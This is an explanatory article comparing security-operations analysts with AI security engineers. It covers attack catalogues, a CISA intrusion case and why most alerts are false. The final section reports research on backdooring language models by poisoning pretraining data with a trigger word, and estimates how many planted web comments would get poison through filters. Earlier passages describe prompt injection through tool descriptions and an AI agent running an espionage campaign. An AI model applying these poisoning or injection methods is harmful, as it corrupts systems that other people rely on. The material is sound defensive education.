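# How AI security engineering differs from cybersecurity analysis: the threats each job covers and the work each does

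## The two jobs and the threats each is expected to handle

Cybersecurity is the protection of computers, networks and data from deliberate theft, tampering and disruption. A security analyst monitors an organisation's systems for attacks, checks whether alerts from monitoring software are real, and starts the response when they are. An AI security engineer designs, tests and maintains protections for machine learning models and the products that rely on them. A machine learning model is software that gets its behaviour from patterns in data, whereas an ordinary program follows rules written by a programmer. The best-known kind today is the large language model (LLM), which learns from text and produces text, and in many products also operates other software.

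The two jobs overlap. Models run on servers that staff log in to with passwords, and a thief with a stolen password can copy a model much as they would copy a customer list. A cybersecurity analyst may well catch the thief. But someone can also attack a model by posting a paragraph of text on a public web page for the model to read, and every login and network connection at the victim company may still look normal. These attacks are the main reason to have AI security engineers.

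### Who works in a security operations centre

Most analysts work in a security operations centre (SOC), an in-house or hired team that monitors an organisation's systems, often around the clock, and handles security incidents. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people who work in SOCs at 17 organisations: seven analysts, nine security engineers, three red teamers and six managers or chief information security officers. The interviewees were chosen to cover the roles, so the proportions mean little, but the list is a good guide to who works in a SOC.

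Suppose someone logs in to an accountant's work account at three in the morning from a country where the company has no staff. A security engineer wrote the rule that raises the alert, and keeps the software behind it running. An analyst reads the alert and decides whether the accountant is on holiday or an intruder has the password. If it's an intruder, an incident responder locks the account, disconnects any infected machine and works out what the intruder touched. In a small team, the analyst may do this too. Red teamers attack the organisation with its permission to find weaknesses before real attackers do, and they may have tried a similar login a month earlier to test the rule. The manager is responsible for the budget and the company's legal duties.

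The word "engineer" causes some confusion because a security operations center (SOC) also has security engineers, who build and tune the equipment that monitors the company's network. An AI security engineer protects models, and may work in a product team or a research group and never see the SOC's alert queue.

"AI security engineer" is also a much looser title than "SOC analyst". One person with that title might spend the week trying to get a chatbot to reveal other customers' data, while another checks where training data came from, and another decides which staff may copy a model's files. None of Thurner and colleagues' interviewees held such a job, but this is weak evidence about how common it is, since the researchers recruited only from SOCs. They expected participants to be experts in security but not necessarily in machine learning, so they presented five risks particular to LLMs,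 such as made-up answers and over-reliance. They left out attack methods like prompt injection, in which a model follows text in its input as an instruction although its operator or user never meant it to. Participants kept bringing up such attacks anyway, so people in SOCs have evidently heard of these threats, whether or not they have the tools to deal with them.

### Three meanings of "AI security"

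The phrase "AI security" adds to the confusion because people use it for three kinds of work. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) separates them and gives each a one-word name in its draft guidance for organisations that use AI, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025).

"Secure" means protecting AI systems themselves. This covers their models, data, prompts and suppliers, and also AI agents, which are language models connected to tools so that they can take actions as well as write text. An insurer that uses a model to set premiums needs this protection, and so does a power company that uses one to balance its grid.

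"Defend" means using AI for security work, such as sifting through many alerts or suggesting what to do during an attack.

"Thwart" means resisting attackers who use AI. These attackers may go after ordinary targets. In a study of how attackers use AI, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes an espionage campaign it disrupted in November 2025. The campaign got the highest possible risk score, 100, although the attackers used about as many techniques as a medium-risk group would. They stood out because they had an AI agent run the stages of the attack for them.

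The AI security engineer works mainly on Secure, which covers protecting AI systems. The analyst handles the AI-enabled attacks that belong under Thwart, which look like other intrusions but are faster and more numerous. The analyst is also the likely user of any AI tools the organisation buys under Defend. The two jobs overlap in one place, because a tool that sorts alerts with a language model is itself an AI system that somebody has to secure.

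The Profile's wording is provisional. NIST published it as a preliminary draft in December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026. NIST planned to release a fuller public draft during 2026, but as of early December 2026 the December 2025 text still appears to be the latest. The draft gives a rough idea of how much of AI security is new. It goes through the outcomes in NIST's general cybersecurity framework one by one and adds notes about AI. Where AI changes nothing, the entry is just "standard cybersecurity practices apply", according to the National Law Review's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft of Cyber AI Profile* (2026).

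### The life of a model, and where attackers can reach it

Building and running a model involves five steps: data, training, testing, deployment and operation. A bank that wanted an assistant to answer customers' questions would go through them roughly as follows.

It would start by gathering data, such as old customer conversations, its loan rules and perhaps a public collection of text. Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025), in *Threat Modeling for AI*, call the dataset the most critical and sensitive asset of any machine learning system. An attacker can steal the dataset, or poison it by adding material so that the finished model behaves as the attacker wants.

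In training, a computer adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, until the model's answers fit the data. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone who copies the file has the model. Someone with access to the training machines can also change the training settings. During training, poisoned data can leave the model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger.

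The bank's staff test the model by asking it questions and recording where it fails. An attacker who obtains the list of failures learns what to try, so Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues count test results among the assets that need protection. An attacker who can falsify the results can instead mislead developers, who use them to choose settings and safeguards.

To deploy the model, the bank copies the weights to its servers and connects the model to its website, search tools and customer records. An attacker might swap the weights for a doctored file, hide malicious code in a software component that the bank downloads, or exploit an assistant whose account can open far more records than it needs.

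Once the assistant is running, anyone with a customer account can use it. Attackers can try wordings that make it break its rules, or plant instructions in a document it will read. They can also collect thousands of its answers and use them to train their own model, a method called distillation. Some attacks become easier if the system also returns details such as a confidence score, which indicates how sure the model is.

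An attacker who controls an early step usually gets some control over the later ones, but less. In the terms of Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues, someone who can "make arbitrary changes" to training data can only "influence" the resulting model. Similarly, an attacker who controls one part of something usually has only limited control over the whole. Many assistants read a short description of each tool they may use. Whoever writes one of those descriptions can't read or rewrite the rest of the model's input, but the few lines they add can be enough for a prompt injection.

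An attack can also combine old and new kinds of vulnerability, which are weaknesses that let an attacker make a system break its security rules. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues separate conventional vulnerabilities, in the hardware and software around a model, from AI-based ones, where the attacker manipulates the model or steals it or its training data. In their example of a combined attack, an ordinary programming flaw lets an attacker insert code that alters the model's input. The altered input carries a prompt injection, which then affects other users and other agents. An analyst could spot the programming flaw but miss the prompt injection and its effects, and an engineer who looks only at prompts could miss the flaw that made the injection possible.

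Models differ from other software most in how they are repaired. A programmer can fix a bad rule in an ordinary program by changing the line of code that contains it. But nobody wrote a model's rules. A computer inferred them from data, so developers can change them only indirectly, by changing the data or the training. Megas and colleagues describe weaknesses in AI systems generally as harder to find, verify, diagnose and document than those in other computer systems. Even after that, they can be hard to fix, since some are inherent in the model or its training data.

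Protecting all five steps is also difficult because few organisations carry out all five. Building a model from scratch is so expensive that developers often start from someone else's model or dataset. They may know little or nothing about how its makers collected the data or who had access to the training machines. The bank's engineer then has to write down assumptions about a product without being able to inspect it, and plan for some of them to be wrong.

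### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security staff of every kind classify harm by which of three properties it damages. Confidentiality means that only authorized people can read something, integrity means that only authorized people can change it, and availability means that it works when people need it.

| | Conventional example | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | An intruder copies a bank's customer database. | A user gets a chatbot to repeat private records from its training data. |
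| Integrity | An intruder changes the account number on a supplier's invoice. | An attacker poisons the training data of a fraud detector so that it passes certain payments. |
| Availability | Criminals encrypt a hospital's files and demand a ransom. | An attacker floods an assistant with long, costly requests until other users get no answers. |

Yes-or-no answers about confidentiality, integrity and availability are too coarse for AI models. Someone who can only send questions to a chatbot never opens the file of weights, but still learns something about the model from each answer. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues therefore split confidentiality into four grades: an attacker may be able to read all of an asset, read part of it, infer its properties from how it behaves, or only observe whether and how often a system uses it. They also split integrity into four grades and leave availability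 whole, which makes nine abilities an attacker might have. The scheme comes from three Intel researchers and is not a standard, but it helps an engineer ask how much a stranger could learn from a thousand answers, which a check on who may open the file would not reveal.

Some AI problems don't fit neatly under confidentiality, integrity or availability. If a user persuades a chatbot to write a convincing scam letter, nobody has read a secret, altered a file or slowed the service. The letter could be called an integrity failure, but that uses the term more broadly than usual.

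### Two catalogues of attacks

MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, publishes two free catalogues of how attackers behave. ATT&CK covers intrusions into computers and networks, and ATLAS covers attacks on AI systems. Both list tactics, which are an attacker's aims along the way (such as getting in, stealing passwords or carrying off data), and techniques, which are ways to achieve those aims. ATLAS is modelled on ATT&CK, and MITRE presents the two as complementary.

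ATT&CK is older and larger than ATLAS. Its main part, which covers company systems, has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques in version 20, released on 13 October 2026 (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026). ATLAS has 16 tactics. Its May 2026 release, the latest with an available technique count, had roughly 101 techniques, or about 170 including sub-techniques, according to CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*, a reference page for security staff. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that ATLAS now comes out monthly, so the December count is probably higher.

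MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 66 ATLAS techniques for September 2025, about 50% more than eight months earlier. Many of the additions concern language models and agents. MITRE (2026) describes ATT&CK as "grounded in real-world observations", whereas ATLAS also includes demonstrations by red teams and researchers, so its growth doesn't measure an increase in real attacks. Since September 2025, each ATLAS technique has carried a label for the evidence behind it. A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if a red team has made it work on a realistic system, and "realized" if attackers have used it in an actual incident. An engineer with limited time would do well to start with the realized techniques.

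Fourteen of the 16 ATLAS tactics have a counterpart in ATT&CK, according to the data file for the July release (MITRE, 2026). The other two are AI Model Access (getting any kind of access to a model, from asking it questions to knowing its internals) and AI Attack Staging (preparing an attack on a particular model).

Both catalogues include a technique called "Search Open Technical Databases". In ATT&CK it means looking up public technical records about a target, such as who registered its internet addresses. In ATLAS it means reading the target's research papers and engineering blogs to learn which models it uses. In both cases the attacker is gathering information before an attack, and the target has little chance of noticing.

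The ATLAS technique "Acquire Public AI Artifacts" has no link to any ATT&CK technique, and MITRE labels it "realized". The attacker downloads models, datasets or configuration files that the target uses, or similar ones, then builds a stand-in for the target's model and practises on it. If the files are on the target's own servers, the target may have a record of who downloaded them. If they are on a public site, the practice happens entirely on the attacker's machines, and an analyst may have nothing to see until the finished attack arrives. The engineer has more influence over this threat than the analyst, because someone decides which files to publish.

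The division of threats between ATLAS and ATT&CK is changing. CyberDefenders argues for ATLAS on the grounds that ATT&CK doesn't cover poisoning a training set or extracting a model through its public interface. That description predates version 20 of ATT&CK, in which MITRE added some AI-focused techniques and an entry on an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems. A claim that a technique appears only in ATLAS therefore needs checking against the current versions of both.

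ATT&CK and ATLAS also differ in their coverage of detection, which matters more for daily work. For company systems, ATT&CK contains 703 detection strategies and 106 types of record that can reveal an attack, such as logins, new processes and network connections. An analyst can go from the name of a technique to the logs worth searching. MITRE's inventory of the September 2025 ATLAS release had 26 mitigations and 33 case studies but no category for detection, so it suits someone designing protections better than someone monitoring for attacks. Cunningham and Dotter describe work to make ATLAS more practical through scripts that imitate attacks on AI systems, beginning with prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot, so that defenders can see what happens.

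Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues have a more basic complaint about catalogues like ATLAS, which is that a team working from a list of attacks has to go through its product again for each new attack, and needs to see into every part of the system to do so. They propose that the team instead record, for every weakness in a product, which asset an attacker could reach through it and how much control the attacker would gain. The team then reuses those notes whenever a new attack appears. This could save a lot of work when a catalogue grows by half in eight months. The method still needs somebody who knows the attacks, and its inventors see it as a complement to the existing lists.

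### NIST's classes of attack

NIST keeps a taxonomy of its own for attacks on machine learning, under the number AI 100-2, with a current edition from 2025. It is much shorter than ATLAS and sorts attacks by what they do to the model. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS解説*, a security company's guide in Japanese, lists four main classes from NIST's work:

- In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input so that a finished model misjudges it, as when a few changes to a malicious file get it past a virus detector.
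- In a poisoning attack, the attacker interferes with the training data or the model before it goes into use.
- In a privacy attack, the attacker uses a model's answers to learn about its training data or about the model itself.
- In an abuse attack, the attacker turns a working system to a purpose that its owner never intended.

For models that generate text or images, the 2025 edition also covers the route an attack takes. A supply-chain attack comes in through data, models or software from outside the organisation. In a direct prompting attack, the user types the hostile text. In an indirect prompt injection, someone else hides hostile text in material the model will read for the user, so the user can be the victim.

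Most of these attackers never need to break into anything, which changes who they are likely to be and where their traces end up.

| | Security analyst | AI security engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | Computers, networks, accounts, stored data | Training data, model weights, test results, prompts, answers, the tools an agent can use |
| Typical attackers | Criminals after money, state spies, dishonest staff | The same people, and also ordinary account holders, rivals who copy a model through its answers, and anyone who can publish text that a model will read |
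| Evidence left behind | Logins, new processes, opened files, network connections | Stored prompts and answers, records of an agent's actions, unusual numbers of requests, records of where data came from; sometimes nothing, if the attacker prepared elsewhere |

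## An intrusion at a US federal agency, and the analyst's working day

In July 2024, attackers broke into the network of a large US federal agency through a server running map software. AI played no known part in the attack, so the case shows an analyst's ordinary work. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps civilian parts of the US government defend their networks, investigated the intrusion. It published its findings on 23 September 2025 in the advisory *CISA Shares Lessons Learned from an Incident Response Engagement*, without naming the agency.

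### Three weeks unnoticed

The agency used GeoServer, free software for publishing maps and other geographic data on the web. Some versions had a critical vulnerability, listed as CVE-2024-36401 in the public register of software flaws. It let a visitor without a password send a request containing program code, which the server would run. The attackers found the vulnerability with Burp Suite, a widely available tool for testing websites, and exploited the flaw to run commands on the server.

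The intruders planted web shells so they could return. A web shell is a small page on a server that runs whatever commands a remote visitor sends. They also installed Stowaway, a free program that relays traffic through a compromised machine, because most of the agency's computers weren't reachable from the internet. Then they scanned the internal network, tried large numbers of passwords, and moved on to a web server and a database server.

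The agency had endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which records activity on laptops and servers, raises alerts and can isolate a machine. Four days after the break-in, the EDR detected Stowaway on the first GeoServer, but nobody at the agency noticed the alert. The attackers carried on until 31 July, when they tried several built-in Windows tools to get a file called 1.txt onto the database server. The EDR flagged the file as suspected malware, and this time the SOC reacted.

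| Date (2024) | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 June or 1 July | The GeoServer vulnerability becomes public. |
| 11 July | Attackers use it to enter the first GeoServer. |
| 15 July | CISA adds the vulnerability to its list of those that attackers are known to use. The EDR detects Stowaway on the first GeoServer, and the agency misses the alert. |
| 24 July | Attackers enter a second GeoServer through the same vulnerability. |
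| 31 July | Attackers reach the database server, and the EDR raises alerts there. |
| 1 August | The SOC sees the alerts, isolates the database server and the first GeoServer, and asks CISA for help. |
| 6 August | Attackers run their last known commands, on the second GeoServer. |
| 8 August to 3 September | CISA carries out its full response. |

CISA's main text dates the disclosure of the vulnerability to 30 June, but the timeline at the end dates it to 1 July. More importantly, according to the main text, the attackers ran a script on the web server on 14 July, but according to the timeline, they first got into it on 31 July. If 14 July is right, they already controlled two machines when the agency missed its alert.

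The attackers went unnoticed for three weeks. They were active for at least 26 days, since they were still running commands on the second GeoServer five days after the SOC isolated the first. CISA doesn't list data theft among the techniques it identified, but it couldn't recover most of the files on the first GeoServer, so it's hard to be sure what the attackers did there.

### CISA's three lessons

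CISA's first lesson is that the agency patched too slowly. The first break-in came eleven days after the vulnerability was disclosed, and the second GeoServer was still vulnerable on 24 July. But federal agencies have a set period to fix vulnerabilities on CISA's list, and that period hadn't ended by 24 July. The attackers had entered the first GeoServer four days before CISA listed the vulnerability, so patching on the day it was listed would have protected only the second server.

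The second lesson concerns the agency's incident response plan, which staff hadn't tested for a long time and which had no procedure for giving outside investigators access. CISA's investigators couldn't connect remotely to the agency's central store of logs, and they had to wait for the change control board, the committee that approves changes to the agency's systems, before installing their own EDR software. Staff would probably have found both problems if they had spent an afternoon talking through an imaginary attack.

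The third lesson is that the agency didn't review its EDR alerts continuously, so it missed the one from the first GeoServer on 15 July. It also had no EDR on the web server to raise an alert.

### One alert, from arrival to handover

An analyst who had opened the 15 July alert when it came in would have followed steps that are much the same in most SOCs. Many of these steps appear in the NICE framework, the US government's catalogue of cybersecurity jobs, which NIST maintains. Its closest match to a SOC analyst is the Defensive Cybersecurity role, for people who analyse data from security tools to reduce risks. CISA lists 43 tasks for this role, and the reference sheet *NICE Framework v2.2.0* gives the same number for the April 2026 version.

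The alert appears in a queue with the name of the machine, the time, the suspicious program and usually a severity score. Many SOCs use security information and event management (SIEM) software, which gathers logs from many systems and raises an alert when log entries match a rule. The analyst's first job is to "validate network alerts", in NICE's wording, which means checking that the reported event really happened.

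The analyst then gathers context, which NICE also lists as a task, "determine causes of network alerts". The machine is a map server that anyone on the internet can reach. CISA found that the attackers had written Stowaway to disk using the account that runs the server's web software. That account would not normally install a relay. The analyst next checks which other programs were running and whether the machine has since connected to an unfamiliar address.

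Analysts sometimes cannot find the cause of an alert in any log. One analyst interviewed for *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) described a flood of unusual network traffic that the networking team, sitting at the next desks, could not explain. Someone had installed a new security tool without telling the SOC. An analyst looking at the Stowaway alert would therefore also ask the server's owners whether they had put Stowaway there.

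The analyst then judges the alert, which NICE describes as telling benign activity from potentially malicious activity. Alert triage means deciding which automated warnings are false, which are harmless and which need investigation. It can be hard when harmless activity looks like an attack. One of Alahmadi and colleagues' interviewees had a customer that sold a piece of furniture called a drop table. "Drop table" is also a database command that deletes a table, and attackers try to insert it through web forms. Every sale set off an alert for a database attack, and the SOC couldn't turn the rule off because a real attack would look the same. The Stowaway alert is easier to judge, because a hidden relay on a public server suggests an intrusion unless somebody can explain it.

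The analyst can now close the alert or escalate it. *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019) describes a tiered arrangement in which Tier 1 analysts investigate first and pass on whatever is beyond their remit or skill. Tier 2 analysts work out which systems the attack has reached, and can block activity or disable an account. Some SOCs have no tiers, and every analyst handles incidents from start to finish. An analyst at an outsourced SOC may be allowed only to tell the customer, who then decides what to do.

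The tasks in the NICE framework include escalating urgent incidents and notifying managers and incident responders. It has no separate task for closing false alerts, which analysts do far more often.

Escalation can fail as well. In 2013 attackers installed malware at the US retailer Target to steal customers' card details. A newly bought detection tool raised an alert, and Target's SOC in Bangalore escalated it to the SOC in Minneapolis, which took no action. Alahmadi and colleagues, who recount the case, add that Target's staff had switched off a feature that could have deleted the malware automatically. Most SOCs avoid such automatic responses, they say, because a false alarm could shut down something the business needs.

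If the alert is real, somebody isolates the machine. The NICE list includes both "isolate malware" and "remove malware". EDR software can cut a server off from the rest of the network in moments, but the public then loses the map service, so the analyst may need permission. Isolation works only on machines the SOC knows about. On 15 July, a search for other computers running the same version of GeoServer could have found the second server nine days before the attackers entered it. On 1 August, the agency isolated the two machines it had linked to the attack, but the attackers still had access to a third.

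The analyst then writes up what happened, how they know, what they did and what remains open. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of one SOC real alarms from that SOC and asked whether each pointed to a true security problem, and why. The employees got 83% of the decisions right but could seldom give a correct reason. The study is tiny and covers only one SOC, but if the result holds elsewhere, the notes in many closed tickets are less reliable than the verdicts, which is a problem for a colleague who has to reopen a ticket.

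That colleague may arrive within hours. In *SANS SOC Survey 2025*, Crowley (2025) found that 79% of SOCs run around the clock, and that the most common size for a fully staffed one is two to ten people. Covering one position all week takes 168 hours, or more than four full-time staff, so even a team of ten can have only about two people on duty at a time. Analysts hand over their open cases at the end of a shift. The closest task to this handover in NICE is the daily report on network events. An analyst who had isolated the GeoServer at 5 p.m. would have to tell the night shift which addresses to watch for and who had agreed to take the maps offline.

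### Why most alerts turn out to be false

The agency's alert looks obvious in hindsight because it is the only one described here. In a real queue, it would have been one of many. The reason is mostly arithmetic, which the figures below illustrate. They don't come from any particular SOC.

Suppose an organisation records 1,000,000 events a day, such as logins, downloads and new connections, and 20 of them are malicious. A detection rule catches 99% of the malicious events and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest.

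- False alerts: 0.1% of 999,980 harmless events is about 1,000.
- True alerts: 99% of 20 malicious events is about 20.
- Share of alerts that are real: 20 out of 1,020, or about 2%.
- Time to check them all at five minutes each: 5,100 minutes, or 85 hours, which is more than ten eight-hour shifts.

A ten-person SOC whose members each work five shifts a week can fill about seven shifts a day, so this rule alone would produce more work than the team could do.

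The rule is very accurate, but harmless events outnumber malicious ones by 50,000 to one, so its tiny error rate on harmless events produces far more false alerts than real ones. Expecting most alerts to be real because a rule is "99% accurate" is known as the base-rate fallacy. Catching the last 1% of attacks would leave the share of real alerts at about 2%. For half the alerts to be real, the rule would have to wrongly flag only about 0.002% of harmless events, a fiftieth of its current rate.

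Real alert queues can be worse. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from one large organisation where only about 0.01% of daily alerts, or one in 10,000, were linked to true attacks. An analyst who opened such alerts at random, one every five minutes, would go about 100 shifts, or roughly five months of work, between real attacks.

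Analysts suffer alert fatigue when a stream of mostly worthless alerts wears them down and they make worse decisions or leave alerts unread. According to Ndichu and colleagues, analysts cope by suppressing whole categories of alert, skimming for high severity scores and trusting those scores too much. A patient attacker can take advantage of each of these habits. Some SOCs now use language models to help sort alerts.

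CISA says that staff at the federal agency weren't reviewing alerts continuously, but it doesn't say why. Staff may have missed the alert because of fatigue, but it's equally possible that nobody had the job of looking at that screen.

### What SOC staff say about false alerts

The number in the title of Alahmadi and colleagues' paper, *99% False Positives*, comes from one lead analyst, who said that "99% of the alarms we generate are false positives" and that the team still had to look at them. A false positive is an alert about something that isn't a threat. People repeat the number as though it were a measurement.

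The researchers surveyed 20 practitioners, then interviewed 21 people from seven SOCs, five of them outsourced. They recruited participants through senior contacts rather than at random, so the numbers can't be generalized to all SOCs. In the survey, 14 people agreed that their tools often produce false positives and two disagreed. The rates they gave varied widely. One respondent found a real threat in one of every 100 alerts investigated, and another found 50 legitimate alerts in every 200.

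Many of the alerts that interviewees called "false" were correct. The tool had found what its rule described, but the organisation already knew about it and had decided to accept it. Alahmadi and colleagues use an interviewee's term for this, "benign trigger". One SOC got a massive number of alerts about outdated versions of Java, a common programming platform, because its customers had a lot of outdated Java. A better detector wouldn't have helped, because someone needed to update the software or tell the SOC to stop reporting it.

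Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that the 99% is mostly benign triggers and isn't the tools' error rate. This matters when a vendor promises to cut false positives, because the vendor's test may not count the alerts that take up most of an analyst's morning.

Interviews that Kokulu and colleagues conducted three years earlier seem to contradict this. Of the 18 SOC analysts and managers they interviewed, 15 said false positives were not a major issue. The most common complaint was poor visibility, meaning the SOC didn't know which devices were on the network or how they connected. Five of the seven analysts who discussed visibility raised it as a problem, and so did six of ten managers.

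Only one of the eight analysts complained about false positives either, which suggests that the managers were not just out of touch. The type of SOC may better explain why the two studies differ. Most of Kokulu and colleagues' interviewees worked in-house, where they could adjust a noisy rule themselves or ask a colleague about it. Analysts in the outsourced SOCs that Alahmadi and colleagues studied felt pressure to report anything suspicious, partly because they feared looking incompetent or being fined. People can also get many false alerts without considering them the main problem. Everyone Kokulu and colleagues interviewed tuned their rules by hand, and one manager said he could get rid of every false positive if he were willing to miss some real attacks.

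Both studies' samples are too small to settle how serious false positives are across the industry. The federal agency both missed an alert it had received and couldn't see anything on the web server.

### Where alerts come from, and what SOCs count

*2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports a larger survey by the SANS Institute, a company that trains security staff. It drew 444 responses from people working in monitoring or security operations, 86 of them SOC analysts. Only about 150 respondents completed the second part, which included the questions on metrics. Another 69 security executives answered a separate questionnaire. SANS sells courses in the skills it asks about, so its advice to spend more on training deserves some caution.

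In the survey, 86% of respondents said their SOC responds to alerts from endpoint software such as EDR, 78% to automated SIEM alerts, and 77% to reports from users. Fewer, 63%, named threat hunting, which means searching for attackers without waiting for an alert. Respondents could choose more than one answer, so the 86% is the share whose SOC acts on endpoint alerts at all. It doesn't measure how many incidents begin that way, although Muncaster (2026), reporting on the survey in *Staffing Is Top SOC Challenge Even as AI Proliferates, Says SANS*, took it to mean that most responses start with endpoint alerts. The figure for user reports is perhaps the most interesting. Despite all the money spent on monitoring, a call to the help desk from an employee about an odd email is still a normal way to find an attack.

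Respondents most often named a lack of skilled staff as the biggest challenge, though only 14% chose it. Among executives, 59% said management pays close attention to the SOC's hiring and retention needs, compared with 32% of practitioners. Crowley writes that this gap has appeared every year, but he also says that 2026 was the first year with a separate questionnaire for executives, so it's unclear what the earlier comparisons were. Meaningful work was named as the most effective way to keep staff by 26% of respondents, and money by 14%. It will be hard to offer meaningful work in a job that consists of closing 96 alerts a shift, nearly all of them false.

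The most common metric was the number of incidents handled, which 70% reported using and which has been the top answer for ten years. Crowley points out that a rising count could mean a better SOC or more attacks. The federal agency's break-in would have counted as one incident whether the SOC caught it on 15 July or on 1 August, even though by the later date the intruders had had 17 more days and had reached at least two more servers.

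Crowley would rather measure the time from detection to containment. That is an improvement, but the result depends on what counts as detection. The agency took 17 days if the clock starts when the EDR first detected Stowaway, but it contained the machines it knew about on the same day that a person saw an alert. Kokulu and colleagues found that half the analysts they asked considered their SOC's metrics ineffective, compared with one manager in ten. This may be because managers like numbers that are easy to collect, while analysts know what those numbers leave out.

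### Known methods, surviving records and repairs that hold

Despite these difficulties, analysts have some advantages in a case like the federal agency's. Attackers reuse methods, so CISA could match the break-in to entries in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue, such as "Exploit Public-Facing Application" and "Web Shell". Most of the tools were free programs that defenders had seen before, and one exploit the attackers tried was for a Linux vulnerability from 2016. CISA also published digital fingerprints of the attackers' files and two of their internet addresses, so that other organisations could search their own logs for the same attackers. A SOC can also rehearse, as CISA suggests, by choosing a technique from the advisory, trying it on its own systems and seeing whether an alert appears.

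The attackers also left records. CISA identified the first scans from web server logs and reconstructed later activity from EDR logs, a list of typed commands, and scraps of output left on disk. Some records did not survive, and CISA never learned how the attackers gained higher privileges on some machines. It recommends keeping detailed logs in a central place separate from the main network, since an attacker who controls a server can often delete the logs on it.

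An AI security engineer would have had little to do here. If the database server had held training data, the analyst would still have handled the intrusion, but the engineer would have needed to check whether the attackers had changed any of the data. That might have meant comparing it with an older copy before anyone trained a model on it.

The repairs are laborious but well understood. Staff revoke every password and key the attackers might have obtained, because a guessed password keeps working after the server is fixed. They wipe the affected machines and reinstall them from clean copies, because a search may have missed a web shell or scheduled command. They also install the GeoServer patch before reconnecting anything. The patch doesn't remove attackers who are already inside, but it stops them from getting back in the same way. Staff can check this by sending the same malicious request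 again and confirming that the server no longer runs the code.

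## Poisoned training data that no intrusion alarm would catch

Someone who wants to tamper with a language model may not have to break into anything, unlike the attackers at the federal agency, who had to break into a server. Developers take most of a model's training text from the public web, where anyone can publish. They use this text for pretraining, the long first stage in which the model learns to predict the next word. In post-training, they use smaller and more carefully chosen data to turn the model into an assistant.

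### How many documents it takes

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) was the largest test up to then of how much poisoned data a backdoor needs. The team, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, published it in October 2025. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (another word for weights) from scratch. Each model got about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) of text per parameter, and the researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text and ran every combination three times, which made 72 models.

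The backdoor was meant to make a model write gibberish whenever its input contained a trigger, the word "SUDO" in angle brackets. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and a long run of random tokens. Anthropic says the team chose gibberish partly because they could measure it during pretraining. A backdoor that makes a model write insecure code, for example, only shows up reliably after further training.

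The researchers tested the models on 300 ordinary excerpts, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of their output. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is, so gibberish scores high. The writing was visibly worse once perplexity rose by 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size by the end of training, while output without the trigger stayed normal. The attack failed when only 100 documents were poisoned.

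### Why the number was a surprise

Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needs to control some percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. Large models would then be fairly safe, because they train on so much text that nobody could write enough poison. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the arithmetic is:

- Training text: 13 billion parameters × 20 = 260 billion tokens.
- Poison: 250 documents × 1,680 tokens on average = 420,000 tokens.
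- Share of the training text: 420,000 out of 260 billion, or 0.00016%. That is about one token in 619,000.
- Documents needed to reach 0.1% instead: about 155,000.

The same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text, a share about 22 times as large. Yet that model had the weakest backdoor of the four, according to Anthropic's charts.

Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which makes up for the dilution. They found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. When they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German at a trigger, they needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples for the attack to succeed more than 80% of the time, whether the whole set had 1,000 examples or 100,000. *SilentCall* (2026) reports that the absolute number of poisoned examples also determines whether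 a backdoor takes hold in AI agents, where the backdoor makes the agent use a tool without the user noticing.

### Getting the documents into the training data

Anthropic doubts that the result helps attackers much, because their main problem is getting the documents into a training set, not writing them. Developers' filters reject most web pages.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often text planted in public comment sections would reach a training set. They inserted comments into saved copies of web pages, to avoid harming real sites, and ran the pages through the open-source filters behind a well-known training set. About 3.4% of pages had comments, 71.9% of the inserted comments survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those passed the filters. At those rates, a planted comment would get through on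 about 0.13% of all pages.

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents in. But most of those pages have no comment section, so the attacker would post closer to 6,300 comments, which a spammer with automated tools could manage. The estimate may overstate the attacker's chances, since a saved page doesn't show what spam protection the live site has, and other developers' filters may be stricter.

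### Harmful behaviour, and survival through later training

Gibberish is only a nuisance, and 13 billion parameters is small next to today's leading models. Souly and colleagues also left open whether their backdoors would survive realistic post-training. Work from 2026 has partly answered whether backdoors can do more serious harm and whether they survive post-training.

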